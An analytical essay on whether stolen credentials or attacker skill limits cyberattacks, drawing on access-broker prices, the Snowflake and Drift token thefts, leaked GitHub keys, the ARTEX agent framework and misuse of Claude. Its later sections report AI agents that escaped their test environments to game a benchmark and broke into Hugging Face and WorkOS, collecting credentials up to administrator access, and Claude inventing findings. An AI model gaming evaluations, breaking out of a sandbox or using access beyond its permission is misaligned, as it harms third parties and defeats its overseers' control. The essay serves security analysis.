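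Access to companies costs more. Dark Reading's *Average Cost to Buy Access to a Compromised Company* describes an early survey by the security firm KELA, which covered a year of forum offers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* describes a study of three forums in the second half of 2024 by Rapid7, another security company. Rapid7 studied five forums a year later.

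| Survey | Mean price of access to a company | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| KELA, earlier | $5,400 | Typical price $1,000 |
| Rapid7, late 2024 | About $2,700 | 39% priced at $500 to $1,000 |
| Rapid7, 2025 | About $113,000 | Larger victims than the year before |

The argument for credentials should not rest on a fortyfold rise in one year, even though the rise appears to fit it exactly.

The figures are average asking prices, which a few very expensive offers can raise sharply. If ten sellers in a hundred asked $1.1 million each and the other ninety still asked $2,700, the mean would be about $112,000. Rapid7 also added two forums to the second study and found that the companies on offer had grown along with the prices. DarkOwl cautions that the headline number needs careful reading. Meanwhile, the SANS Institute, a security training organization, summarizes a 2026 report by the cryptocurrency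 analysts Chainalysis under a heading about "cheaper access".

So logins in general are plentiful. Tested, high-privilege access to a large company may be scarce, but these prices are weak evidence of that because they also include the broker's labor, which is partly skill. If AI agents can do that labor, the price of ready-made access should fall toward the price of a raw login. If it stays high anyway, that would be much better evidence that attackers lack access rather than skill.

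### The case that passwords were never the bottleneck

Florêncio and Herley drew a stronger conclusion from low prices, calling passwords "by no means the most important" ingredient in the criminal business. In an example from their paper that Softpedia reported, a login to a bank account holding $5,000 sold for $5. At that price, a buyer breaks even if one login in a thousand pays out in full. Sellers who could empty the accounts themselves would not sell the logins for 0.1% of the balance. On this reasoning, the sellers lacked mules to move the stolen money.

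*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) recounts Brian Krebs's objection that the main victims of stolen banking logins were small and mid-size businesses, which are liable for such losses. This is a good objection to the claim that the mules bear the loss. It is weaker against the claim about scarcity, since a thief who empties a business account still has to send the money somewhere.

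The Snowflake thieves avoided the problem because they never moved money out of anyone's account. They copied data, demanded payment to keep it private, and advertised it for sale on criminal forums. AT&T paid its ransom in bitcoin, which no bank could reverse. Other criminals make money without a ransom. Mandiant describes a group that used stolen logins to take over cloud accounts and mine cryptocurrency at the account holders' expense.

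The attackers still found it hard to get paid. The ransoms come to about $15,000 for each of the 165 organizations, or two and a half cents for each of the 100 million people affected. Wagenius made only around $1,500 from selling stolen data. Demanding money twice for the same data probably made victims less willing to pay, since all they get for a ransom is the thief's promise to stop.

But the shortage of buyers and of victims willing to pay limited the thieves' income much more than it limited the harm. Nobody can undo the copying of 100 million people's call records the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer. The companies' losses were almost four times the ransoms, and a company that refused to pay had still had its data stolen. For this kind of crime, removing a usable password prevents harm even when the thief would have earned nothing by using it.

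Poor earnings could still reduce harm in the long run by discouraging the next group. But Moucka made $495,000, which suggests that the effect is weak for those at the top.

### Snowflake's MFA requirement

In June 2024 Snowflake was still "developing a plan" to make customers adopt multi-factor authentication (MFA) or restrict where logins could come from. Krebs on Security reports that Snowflake has since tightened its password rules and made MFA mandatory on all accounts, but gives no figures for break-ins before and after the change.

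A universal second-factor requirement would probably have a large effect on a repeat of the 2024 campaign. Under it, no old password is enough on its own to log in, even one stolen without Snowflake or the customer knowing. Cleaning up infected computers one at a time could not achieve this, particularly when they belong to contractors. The requirement offers less protection against the theft of login sessions or of the tokens that let other software into a customer's data.

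Attackers have also adapted to MFA elsewhere. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) describes data thieves who phone employees, trick them into giving up their logins, and then register their own devices as the second factor.

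## Keys and tokens held by software: Salesloft Drift and the automated searches of 2026

The second factor that Snowflake now requires protects logins by people. Programs also log in to one another, often when nobody is there to enter a code, using keys and tokens that can work for years. In August 2025, thieves used such tokens to copy customer records from many companies at once. A year later, attackers had AI agents search for software credentials and use the ones they found.

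### How one program gets permission to act in another

Suppose a sales manager wants the chatbot on her company's website to save visitors' details in the customer database, which another firm hosts. If she gave the chatbot her password, it could do everything she can do there. OAuth, the standard system for approving connections between programs, avoids this in four steps.

1. The chatbot sends her browser to the database's own login page, with a list of the permissions it wants.
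2. She logs in there, with her second factor, and approves the list. The chatbot never receives her password.
3. The database gives the chatbot a short-lived code. The chatbot sends it back together with a secret of its own, which shows that the request comes from the real chatbot.
4. The database issues an access token, which often lasts about an hour, and usually a refresh token, which the chatbot can exchange for new access tokens until it expires or someone cancels it.

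MFA protects only the second step. After that, the chatbot's token usually works for whoever holds it, like the token in the accountant's browser. Asking her for a code every time wouldn't work, because the chatbot has to run while she is asleep. Changing her password may not help, because some services leave existing tokens valid. A thief usually also needs the chatbot's own secret to use a refresh token, but someone who has broken into the chatbot company may well find both.

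OAuth also has a form in which no user logs in. An administrator approves an application once, and from then on the application logs in as itself with its secret. Anyone who has a copy of that secret can do whatever the application is allowed to do.

### The Drift thefts

Drift was a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, a widely used service for storing customer records. Salesloft therefore held tokens for many companies' Salesforce accounts.

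Salesloft traced the theft to its own account on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. An intruder got into that account months before the theft, later reached the cloud systems that ran Drift, and took customers' tokens from them. In August 2025 the thieves used the tokens to export records from Salesforce. The tokens were valid and belonged to an application that Salesforce customers had approved, so the thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce.

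Google's threat analysts found that the thieves then searched the exported records for more credentials, including passwords, cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake. People who ask for technical help often paste a password or key into the request, and it stays in the customer record long after the problem is solved. A chatbot that collects sales leads has little need to read old support requests, so narrower permissions would probably have kept the thieves from getting many of those credentials.

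Salesloft and Salesforce responded by cancelling Drift's tokens for Salesforce all at once. This cut the thieves off from every customer's records, including those of customers who had not yet heard about the theft. It did not disable the keys in the records the thieves had already copied, because other companies had issued those keys. Each customer had to find the keys in its own stolen records and replace them one by one.

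A Salesloft customer could have had MFA on every employee's account and still have lost its records, because the tokens that gave access to those records were on Salesloft's systems. The thieves may have needed skill to get into Salesloft, but they didn't need to break into each customer separately.

### Keys left in public code

Many of the credentials that software uses can be read without logging in. A developer writes a key into a program while testing it, forgets the key is there, and publishes the code. Deleting the key later may not help, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of the code.

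The best count of such keys comes from *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) by Truffle Security, a company that sells software for finding exposed keys. The company's researchers searched a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub projects, collected up to August 2025 for training AI models. In July 2026 they tried each credential they found on the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. Half of those had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. The snapshot did not include earlier versions of the code, so the true number was probably higher.

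GitHub now blocks uploads that contain a key it recognizes. Truffle Security estimated that this roughly halves the rate at which those kinds of key reach public code. But 51.8 percent of the working credentials were of kinds GitHub does not recognize, and the block cannot remove keys that were already public.

GitGuardian, a competitor of Truffle Security, detected about 29 million new "secrets", the industry's word for passwords, keys and tokens in code, on public GitHub in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before (GitGuardian, 2026). That figure includes many that may never have worked or that someone has since cancelled, so it does not contradict Truffle Security's much smaller number.

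GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of the credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2025, and over 64 percent still worked a year later. Owners therefore cancelled less than a tenth of the remaining credentials that year. At that rate, half of the rest would take more than seven years to be cancelled.

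Owners have a reason to hesitate before cancelling a leaked key, because doing so stops every program that depends on it, and a firm may not know which programs those are. GitGuardian mostly blames the lack of any workable procedure for replacing leaked keys. It sells such procedures, and Truffle Security also profits from alarm about leaks. But because a key either works or doesn't, these figures are harder to inflate than most vendor statistics.

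They give much less information about what the keys open, since a working key to a student's weather app counts the same as one to a bank's cloud account. GitGuardian ran a narrower search for the keys that GitHub applications use to prove their identity. It found 474 that had leaked and still worked, some with administrator access, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*.

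### ARTEX: five minutes from search to theft

On July 26, 2026, a developer calling himself Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for testing the security of computer systems. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers adopted it within weeks. The developer withdrew the code in October after reports of abuse, but users had already made more than 12,000 copies.

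Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who had ARTEX search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. The agents then logged in as those applications and acted inside the organizations that had approved them. Zorz reports that they took the contents of key stores, as well as keys to stored files and AI services. In one case, an agent stole data five minutes after starting its search.

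When some of that agent's requests failed because they were in the wrong format for the service, it corrected them without human help and was getting data about 28 seconds later, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee. A simple script would probably have stopped at the error. The correction is routine for a programmer, but someone who had never used the service might have spent an afternoon on it.

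People still chose the goal, and in some campaigns they also intervened during the attack. Zorz reports that the security company CrowdStrike found a China-linked group using ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, with a human operator steering the agents at key decision points. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX, the agentic AI framework* (2026) names six groups that used ARTEX, all of which already had their own methods of attack and used ARTEX to speed them up. So most of the known users were not beginners, though Microsoft's analysts may be less likely to notice beginners.

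Several of the larger ARTEX figures count attempts. Another Chinese group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organization's area of Microsoft's cloud), but the figure doesn't show how many it got into. According to Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 012*, the FBI warned on November 13 that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, though "some" could mean a few intrusions or hundreds.

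Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, describes more clearly how the attackers used what they found. From October 28, Microsoft saw a single internet address sign in to several organizations' tenants with leaked application credentials that were still valid. In one case the attackers stole more credentials, copied stored data and ran AI services at the victim's expense.

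A security researcher caused one of the ARTEX break-ins by accident. He was using ARTEX to measure how well AI agents attack computers when his agent got out of its isolated test environment. It broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that sells login software to developers, and copied customer data. The researcher deleted the data, and WorkOS accepted that the intrusion was unintended. Most employees don't misuse their access because they have no motive to, but this break-in happened even though nobody involved wanted to attack WorkOS.

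### Harvesting from servers

The agents in the GitHub searches started with credentials that anyone could have read. In two other campaigns, attackers broke into servers to collect credentials.

From November 9 to 19, 2026, an attacker used React2Shell, a known flaw in popular software for building websites, to enter servers whose owners had not installed the update. CloudSEK, the security company that uncovered the campaign, reports in *React2Keys* that the attacker took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims. The credentials included keys to cloud services, AI services, databases, payment systems and cryptocurrency exchanges.

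CloudSEK calls the campaign AI-powered, but much of it seems to have been ordinary automation. According to IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026), the attacker's system detected new websites within minutes of their launch, tried to exploit the flaw on them, and copied any credentials it recognized. A fixed program can do all of that. AIAIAI.FYI's *React2Keys campaign stole 50,000+ credentials from 19,000 hosts via React2Shell flaw* (2026) describes a more specific role for AI, helping to test the stolen keys. A person had to assemble the system, and the toolkit CloudSEK recovered contained more than 900,000 files.

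The attacker stole an average of between two and three credentials per victim, but a stolen key has not necessarily been used. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) describes the attacker as "stealing, validating, and stockpiling" the credentials, and validating a key may mean only checking that it still works. CloudSEK connects the attacker with compromised systems at more than 400 organizations, which is a better guide to the harm so far than the number of credentials stolen.

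The attacker used some of what he stole right away. CloudSEK found that he was using stolen resources to run further attacks, and *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) says the victims paid for most of the operation. Stolen keys to AI services help an attacker run further attacks because they supply skill as well as access.

Agents had a larger part in the September campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google threat intelligence group that reported it, called it a "mass exploitation campaign", which suggests that here, too, the attackers got in through software flaws. The Hacker News reports that the stolen credentials belonged to third parties. It is not publicly known how many of them the attackers went on to use.

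The agents coordinated established tools and made tactical decisions with much less human involvement than before, but Google's analysts did not regard this as fully autonomous hacking. CyberInsider reports that the analysts had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit new flaws from start to finish without people.

Google also describes TeamPCP, a group that steals developers' credentials by planting malicious code in software packages they download. TeamPCP then sells the credentials or shares them with gangs that demand ransoms. The thefts can therefore lead to break-ins months later that are attributed to another group.

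Installing the React2Shell update prevents further thefts through that flaw but doesn't cancel the keys already stolen. The server's owner also has to replace every credential that was on it, and GitGuardian's retests suggest that many owners won't.

### Whether agents make access less scarce

These campaigns are evidence against the second premise of the argument for credentials, which is that AI supplies skill more readily than access. An attacker can now start with no credentials, give an agent a goal, and get working keys to other people's systems within minutes.

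Searching public code for credentials has long been easy. Truffle Security found half a million working credentials with a conventional scanner, and criminals could have done the same years ago. Help Net Security reports that GitGuardian has catalogued about 45 AI attack programs, counting variants, and that only four include a dedicated scanner for secrets. The others rely on general abilities such as reading web pages and running commands.

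Agents help more with working out what a key is for. For about 46 percent of the critical secrets that GitGuardian finds, the issuer offers no way to check that kind of secret, so a searcher has to judge from the surrounding code what it opens and whether it matters. That used to take a knowledgeable person's time, and for years nobody had spent that time on the Snowflake passwords.

In the invented example with 200 organizations, this mostly raises *K*, the number of break-ins attackers can handle. Whether it also raises *C*, the number of organizations with usable credentials, depends on whether a key counts as usable when it is public but no attacker has noticed it. Owners should count it, because they can cancel it before anyone finds it. An attacker can't use a key he hasn't found, so for him the agent's discovery is new access.

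According to the title of the Help Net Security article, agents hunt secrets "faster than teams can revoke them". A second invented example shows when that speed matters. Suppose ten keys leak every day, and owners cancel each key the same number of days after it leaks. A slow searcher finds each key 60 days after it leaks, and a fast one finds it after one day. If keys last 100 days, the slow searcher can use each key for 40 days and so has 400 working keys at any time. The fast searcher has 990.

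| Days a key works after leaking | Working keys known to the slow searcher | Working keys known to the fast searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 7,240 | 7,830 |
| 100 | 400 | 990 |
| 50 | 0 | 490 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Truffle Security found that keys stayed exposed for a median of 784 days. If keys last that long, searching 60 times faster gives an attacker only 8 percent more of them. So for now the speed of the agents matters much less than the number of attackers who can use them. Speed would matter if owners cancelled keys sooner. If they did so within 50 days, the slow searcher would get no keys, while the fast one would still get 490. To stop an agent that needs five minutes, cancellation would have to be automatic.

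AI also adds to the supply of leaked keys. GitGuardian found a secret in about 3.2 percent of code uploads written with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, twice the usual rate. GitGuardian suggests that part of the reason may be inexperienced users ignoring the tool's warnings. Leaks of keys to AI services rose 81 percent in 2025, to about 1.3 million.

The most worrying possibility is that each break-in yields the credentials for others. The Drift thieves used one company's systems to reach its customers' records, where they found keys for other services. At Hugging Face in July 2026, agents also used exposed tokens to get further. If each organization that attackers enter gives them working credentials for *m* others on average, and *m* is below 1, then *S* initial break-ins lead to *S*/(1 − *m*) in total. With 100 initial break-ins, the total is 200 if *m* is 0.5 and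 1,000 if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, attackers keep getting working credentials until there are no organizations left to enter.

Nobody has measured *m*. Most break-ins probably yield nothing that gives access to another organization, while a few, like the one at Salesloft, give access to many. Agents could raise *m* because they can search every stolen file for keys, whereas a person would read only the promising ones. GitGuardian finds that private code repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, so an agent inside a company has more to find than one searching public GitHub.

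Under this formula, lowering *m* can reduce the total more than preventing initial break-ins does. When *m* is 0.9, halving the initial break-ins reduces the total from 1,000 to 500, but halving *m* reduces it to about 180. Companies can lower *m* without knowing who the attackers are or how skilled their agents have become. They can keep passwords out of support requests, give connected applications fewer permissions, and use tokens that expire quickly or work only for the program that received them.

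## The firewall break-ins of early 2026: an unskilled operator with commercial AI

Most known users of ARTEX were already capable attackers, so their campaigns cannot show whether AI can replace skill. In early 2026, Amazon's security staff found a better test case, an attacker with little skill of his own. They could study him closely because he had left his plans, programs and victims' data on a publicly accessible server.

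### Six hundred firewalls

The American company Fortinet makes FortiGate firewalls, which control the traffic between an organization's network and the internet. Administrators manage a firewall through a login page that outsiders should not be able to reach. Some owners had left that page open to the internet, protected only by a weak password.

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker's programs looked for login pages exposed to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. AWS saw no sign that the attacker used a flaw in the firewalls. It thinks the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group trying to make money.

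A firewall's settings file contains credentials for the network behind it, including the passwords of people who connect from home. The attacker recovered these passwords and used them to log in. In several organizations he then took over the server that manages everyone's accounts and copied all the credentials on it. In at least one case the top administrator's password was either weak or the same as one stored on the firewall. He also targeted backup servers. Criminals often do this before they lock a victim's files and demand a ransom, but AWS does not report that he locked any files.

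The figure of 600 refers to devices rather than victims, since some of the devices belonged to the same large organization or to a company that manages networks for others.

### What the AI could not do for him

AWS rated the attacker's ability as low to medium. He could run standard attack tools and automate routine jobs, but he relied on AI for much of the rest of the work. The AI wrote programs that sorted the stolen settings files, explored the networks behind the firewalls and tracked the results. It also drew up step-by-step plans with time estimates and expected success rates. AWS thinks this much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded development team.

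The operator used at least two commercial AI services, one for most of the planning and programming and another for extra advice when he needed to get further into a network. He once submitted the complete layout of a victim's network, with working credentials, and asked how to reach the systems he still could not enter.

AI no longer helped the operator when a network did not match the plan. He could not repair a failed attack or think of a different one. His notes record repeated failures against networks whose owners had installed the updates, closed the connection he needed or used a different operating system. He tried known flaws in several products, mostly without success. In his final assessment of one victim, he called its key systems "well-protected". He usually gave up on such targets and looked for easier ones.

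The operator needed a password to get past the login page, and better programming would not have got him past a strong one. A second factor would probably have stopped him there too. Once inside, he was limited by skill instead, because he had plenty of credentials but did not know how to make full use of them.

AI probably made more difference inside the networks than at the login page. Criminals were guessing passwords in bulk long before they had AI agents, and a fairly simple program can do it.

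### Two operators who used Claude

Anthropic described two attackers in 2025 who relied more heavily on its model, Claude. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, covers a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. He threatened to publish the stolen data unless they paid him, and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. Claude analyzed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

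This operator gave Claude a file of standing instructions that included his preferred methods, a checklist for each new network and a cover story that he was an authorized security tester. He also supplied some of the access. Anthropic later wrote that he began with compromised VPNs, the remote connections that employees use to reach an internal network. Claude then collected more credentials inside and used them to get further into the network. It also scanned thousands of other remote-access systems for weaknesses.

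His instructions named specialized techniques, which suggests that he had expertise, although he could have got the names from an AI model. He is therefore a better example of one person doing a team's work than of a beginner doing an expert's work.

The second attacker was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) says the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group's operators picked the targets, told Claude that they worked for a security firm, and built software that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go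 further, and which data to keep.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the system behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. One person could supervise 24 attacks at once if each needed ten minutes of review for every four hours of Claude's work. But the group succeeded against only a handful of its 30 targets, so a shortage of labor was probably not its main problem.

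Once inside, the group used credentials that Claude had taken from internal systems and tested to see what each one opened. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which is easy for a password but harder for a claim that a document is valuable.

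| | Firewall attacker | Extortionist | State-sponsored group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Over 600 firewalls | At least 17 organizations | About 30 targeted, a handful entered |
| First way in | Guessed passwords | Compromised remote connections | Software flaws |
| Human contribution | Running standard tools, asking AI for plans and programs | Instructions, cover story, some access | Targets, attack software, approvals |
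| Reported failures | Plans failed on protected systems | First attempts to hide malware failed | Claude invented credentials and findings |

By September 2026 Anthropic was making the broader claim, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The report describes a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organizations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. It also describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They often gave an agent a credential and a general goal, and let it work out a system they did not understand themselves. Most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials. In one, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

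### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it has found. AWS learned so much about the firewall attacker because he was careless, and a careful one with the same tools might have escaped notice. Both companies also benefit from publishing these accounts, since AWS recommends its own security products in the same article and Anthropic shows that it catches abusers. The cases show that such attacks are possible, but nobody can use them to estimate how common the attacks are.

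The judgment that the attacker lacked skill is also an inference. AWS pointed to programs that broke in unusual situations and had many comments that merely repeated function names. These are signs that AI wrote the code, but an expert in a hurry might use AI too. Abandoning difficult targets doesn't prove much either, because a skilled thief with hundreds of easy targets would do the same. The best evidence is the attacker's own record of failing to fix attacks that had gone wrong. Even so, a skill rating of low to medium means he was not a complete beginner.

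Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each user on how worrying their use of AI was. Users' assessed technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. This fits the idea that skill now matters less.

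But the skill ratings are uncertain, and errors in them would weaken the measured correlation. If only half of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences between people, the true correlation would be about 0.4. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough recorded activity to analyze, which probably left out many people who tried something once and gave up. The score measures how concerning the activity was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

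Most of these users were preparing for attacks. Two-thirds had Claude help with malware, but only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement. Anthropic rated 33 percent of the users in the first half of the year as medium risk or higher and 56 percent in the second half, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on September 22 that software makers had been issuing record numbers of security updates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC, a government agency, does not depend on any one company's customers for its information.

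Some of that rise may come from existing attackers who have switched to AI tools. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and the tools gave them only capabilities that a typical attacker could already get. On this view, AI has so far done more to make attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous than to make attackers more skilled.

### What novices gained in a controlled trial

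A randomized trial avoids both objections, because the researchers choose the participants before any attack begins and compare them with a group that has no AI. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, found little benefit from chatbots overall, but some sign that they helped novices more than technical people. On the easiest of the three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

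Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, so AI seems to have helped them start more than finish. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40 percent of those participants had to ask at least three more times.

The firewall campaign began in the month the trial ended, and their results seem hard to reconcile. Part of the explanation is that the trial's participants had to attack the systems they were given, whereas the firewall attacker didn't care which devices he got into and could try one after another until a password worked. A tool that rarely works against any particular target can still do a lot of harm when used this way. For example, if he could guess the password of one firewall in a hundred, he would get into 600 by trying 60,000.

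The follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues, in which agents solved all the same tasks cheaply, had no novice participants. The researchers ran Claude Code themselves and stepped in only when a process got stuck, so the study measured a model working almost alone. They inferred that a novice could do the same, which is reasonable given how little they contributed, though the novice would still have to install the program and choose a target.

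One of the models also found traces of an earlier model's attack on the same system and used them to save time. A real organization that leaves such traces in place after a break-in could make the next one easier.

The participants in the experiment by Yu and colleagues were penetration testers working with an AI agent, so it didn't test novices or a model on its own. In almost half of their interventions, the testers told the agent what to do next. The largest share, 31 percent, came while they were extending their access after getting in. The firewall attacker got stuck at that stage, so the testers may have been supplying exactly the judgment he lacked.

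AI also made the testers less careful about which systems they targeted. Of the 20 who used it, 15 tried to reach systems they had no permission to attack, compared with 2 of the 20 who worked without it.

### Models alone against simulated networks

Britain's AISI tests what models can do without human help, on networks it builds for the purpose. One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company. According to The Decoder, an attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and the model starts with no credentials and has to steal them along the way. But the model starts with a connection to the network, so the test covers what happens after an attacker has got past the firewall.

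| 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | 0 |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up at a time when models were already improving quickly. The difference between 6 successes and 3 in May could easily be luck, since each count came from only ten attempts.

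The December results are much clearer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security controls and no route planted for the attacker to find. Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, and it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of solving the network in all of them if its true success rate were below 78 percent. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

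Thesis9 also pointed out that a setup error had given the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours and cut off the accounts he was using. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the model's public version refuse such work.

Someone who downloads an open model can avoid those safeguards but gets a model that is less capable of attacks. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release it for download. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the leading models at developing ways to exploit flaws and at attacking "The Last Ones".

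### When the stage behind the login becomes easy

The firewall attacker could get into far more networks than he could take over. The December tests suggest that the best models could now do much of the work he failed at, at least where nobody is watching. If criminals get models that good, each weak login will become more dangerous.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the 600 firewalls protects a separate network and the attacker can take over 5 percent of the networks he enters. He would take over 30 networks. With a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time, he would take over 480.

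| Firewalls he can log in to | Takeovers at 5% success | Takeovers at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 480 |
| 300 | 15 | 240 |

Requiring a second factor on half of the firewalls costs the owners the same in both cases, but it saves 15 networks from the first attacker and 240 from the second. An 80 percent success rate is probably too high for networks with active defenders, but securing the login still becomes more valuable as the attacker becomes more skilled at what comes after it.

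This reasoning fails if AI also gives attackers a way in that needs no login. The firewall attacker could not develop one, but a few months later the French-speaking activist did. With Claude's help, he exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The flaw let him create an administrator account without any valid credential, so stronger passwords on the existing accounts would not have stopped him. Anthropic says the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites.

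## Hugging Face, July 2026: AI agents that gathered credentials as they went

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the activist, the agents exploited flaws mainly to get credentials, and they got much further with the credentials than they had with the flaws.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. They left their test environment to look for answers to the benchmark. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. They examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning and found that about 700 agents took part, mainly hoping to learn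 how the benchmark's scoring worked.

### From a public dataset to administrator access

The agents began looking for credentials because they lacked access. On the morning of July 9, one of them found a promising dataset on Hugging Face whose owner approved each reader by hand. It asked on a message board the agents had improvised whether any of them had a Hugging Face login. About a day later, another agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on the same site, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. It posted them on the message board, where hundreds of agents could use them.

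Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working credentials, not 14. The difference hardly matters, because one was enough to upload a file.

At first the credentials were of little use because they belonged to ordinary users and did not give access to other people's private datasets. The agents spent the rest of July 10 asking dataset owners for access, which a few granted, and trying to register their own accounts. OpenAI has seen no sign that any registration succeeded.

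About 19 hours after the discovery, an agent uploaded a file that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed datasets. A worker, one of the servers that do this processing, returned its own settings, including production credentials, which the company's live systems use. Within half an hour, these credentials were also on the message board.

At 16:07 on July 11 (all times are UTC), an agent used a second flaw to run its own commands on a worker. From then on the agents relied mostly on credentials. In a little over four hours they had a key to Hugging Face's code repositories and another to its VPN. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one stored secret contained 136 production keys.

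Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's own account to read the secret of a tool that manages access to the company's clusters, which are groups of servers run as one system. The secret let it list about 54 clusters, which is far less than controlling them. OpenAI reports the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster and a program with extensive rights in another. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's own timeline describes administrator access to several clusters and attributes it to a setup error that had given a shared account full rights.

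The agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrator access in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI. Over the next day they used the VPN key to connect an outside server to Hugging Face's internal network, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's messaging system and dozens of keys to other companies' services. A thief could have tried those keys to reach more victims.

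The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected with the benchmark, according to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). With administrator rights, they could have deleted data or locked it for ransom. By the end, the agents' goal was limiting the harm, rather than their skill or access. They were looking for information about the benchmark, and most of what they could reach was irrelevant to it.

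### Which steps needed a credential

| July 2026 | Access gained | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | The internet, from OpenAI's test environment | Flaw |
| 9 | A rented server, used as a base | Flaw, possibly also a key |
| 10 | 14 Hugging Face user credentials | Neither, as they were public |
| 11, early morning | Production credentials from a worker | Both |
| 11, afternoon | Control of workers | Both |
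| 11, evening | Stored secrets, including VPN and code keys | Credential |
| 11–12, around midnight | Administrator rights in a cluster | Credential |
| 12 | A private file from a user's account | Forged credential |
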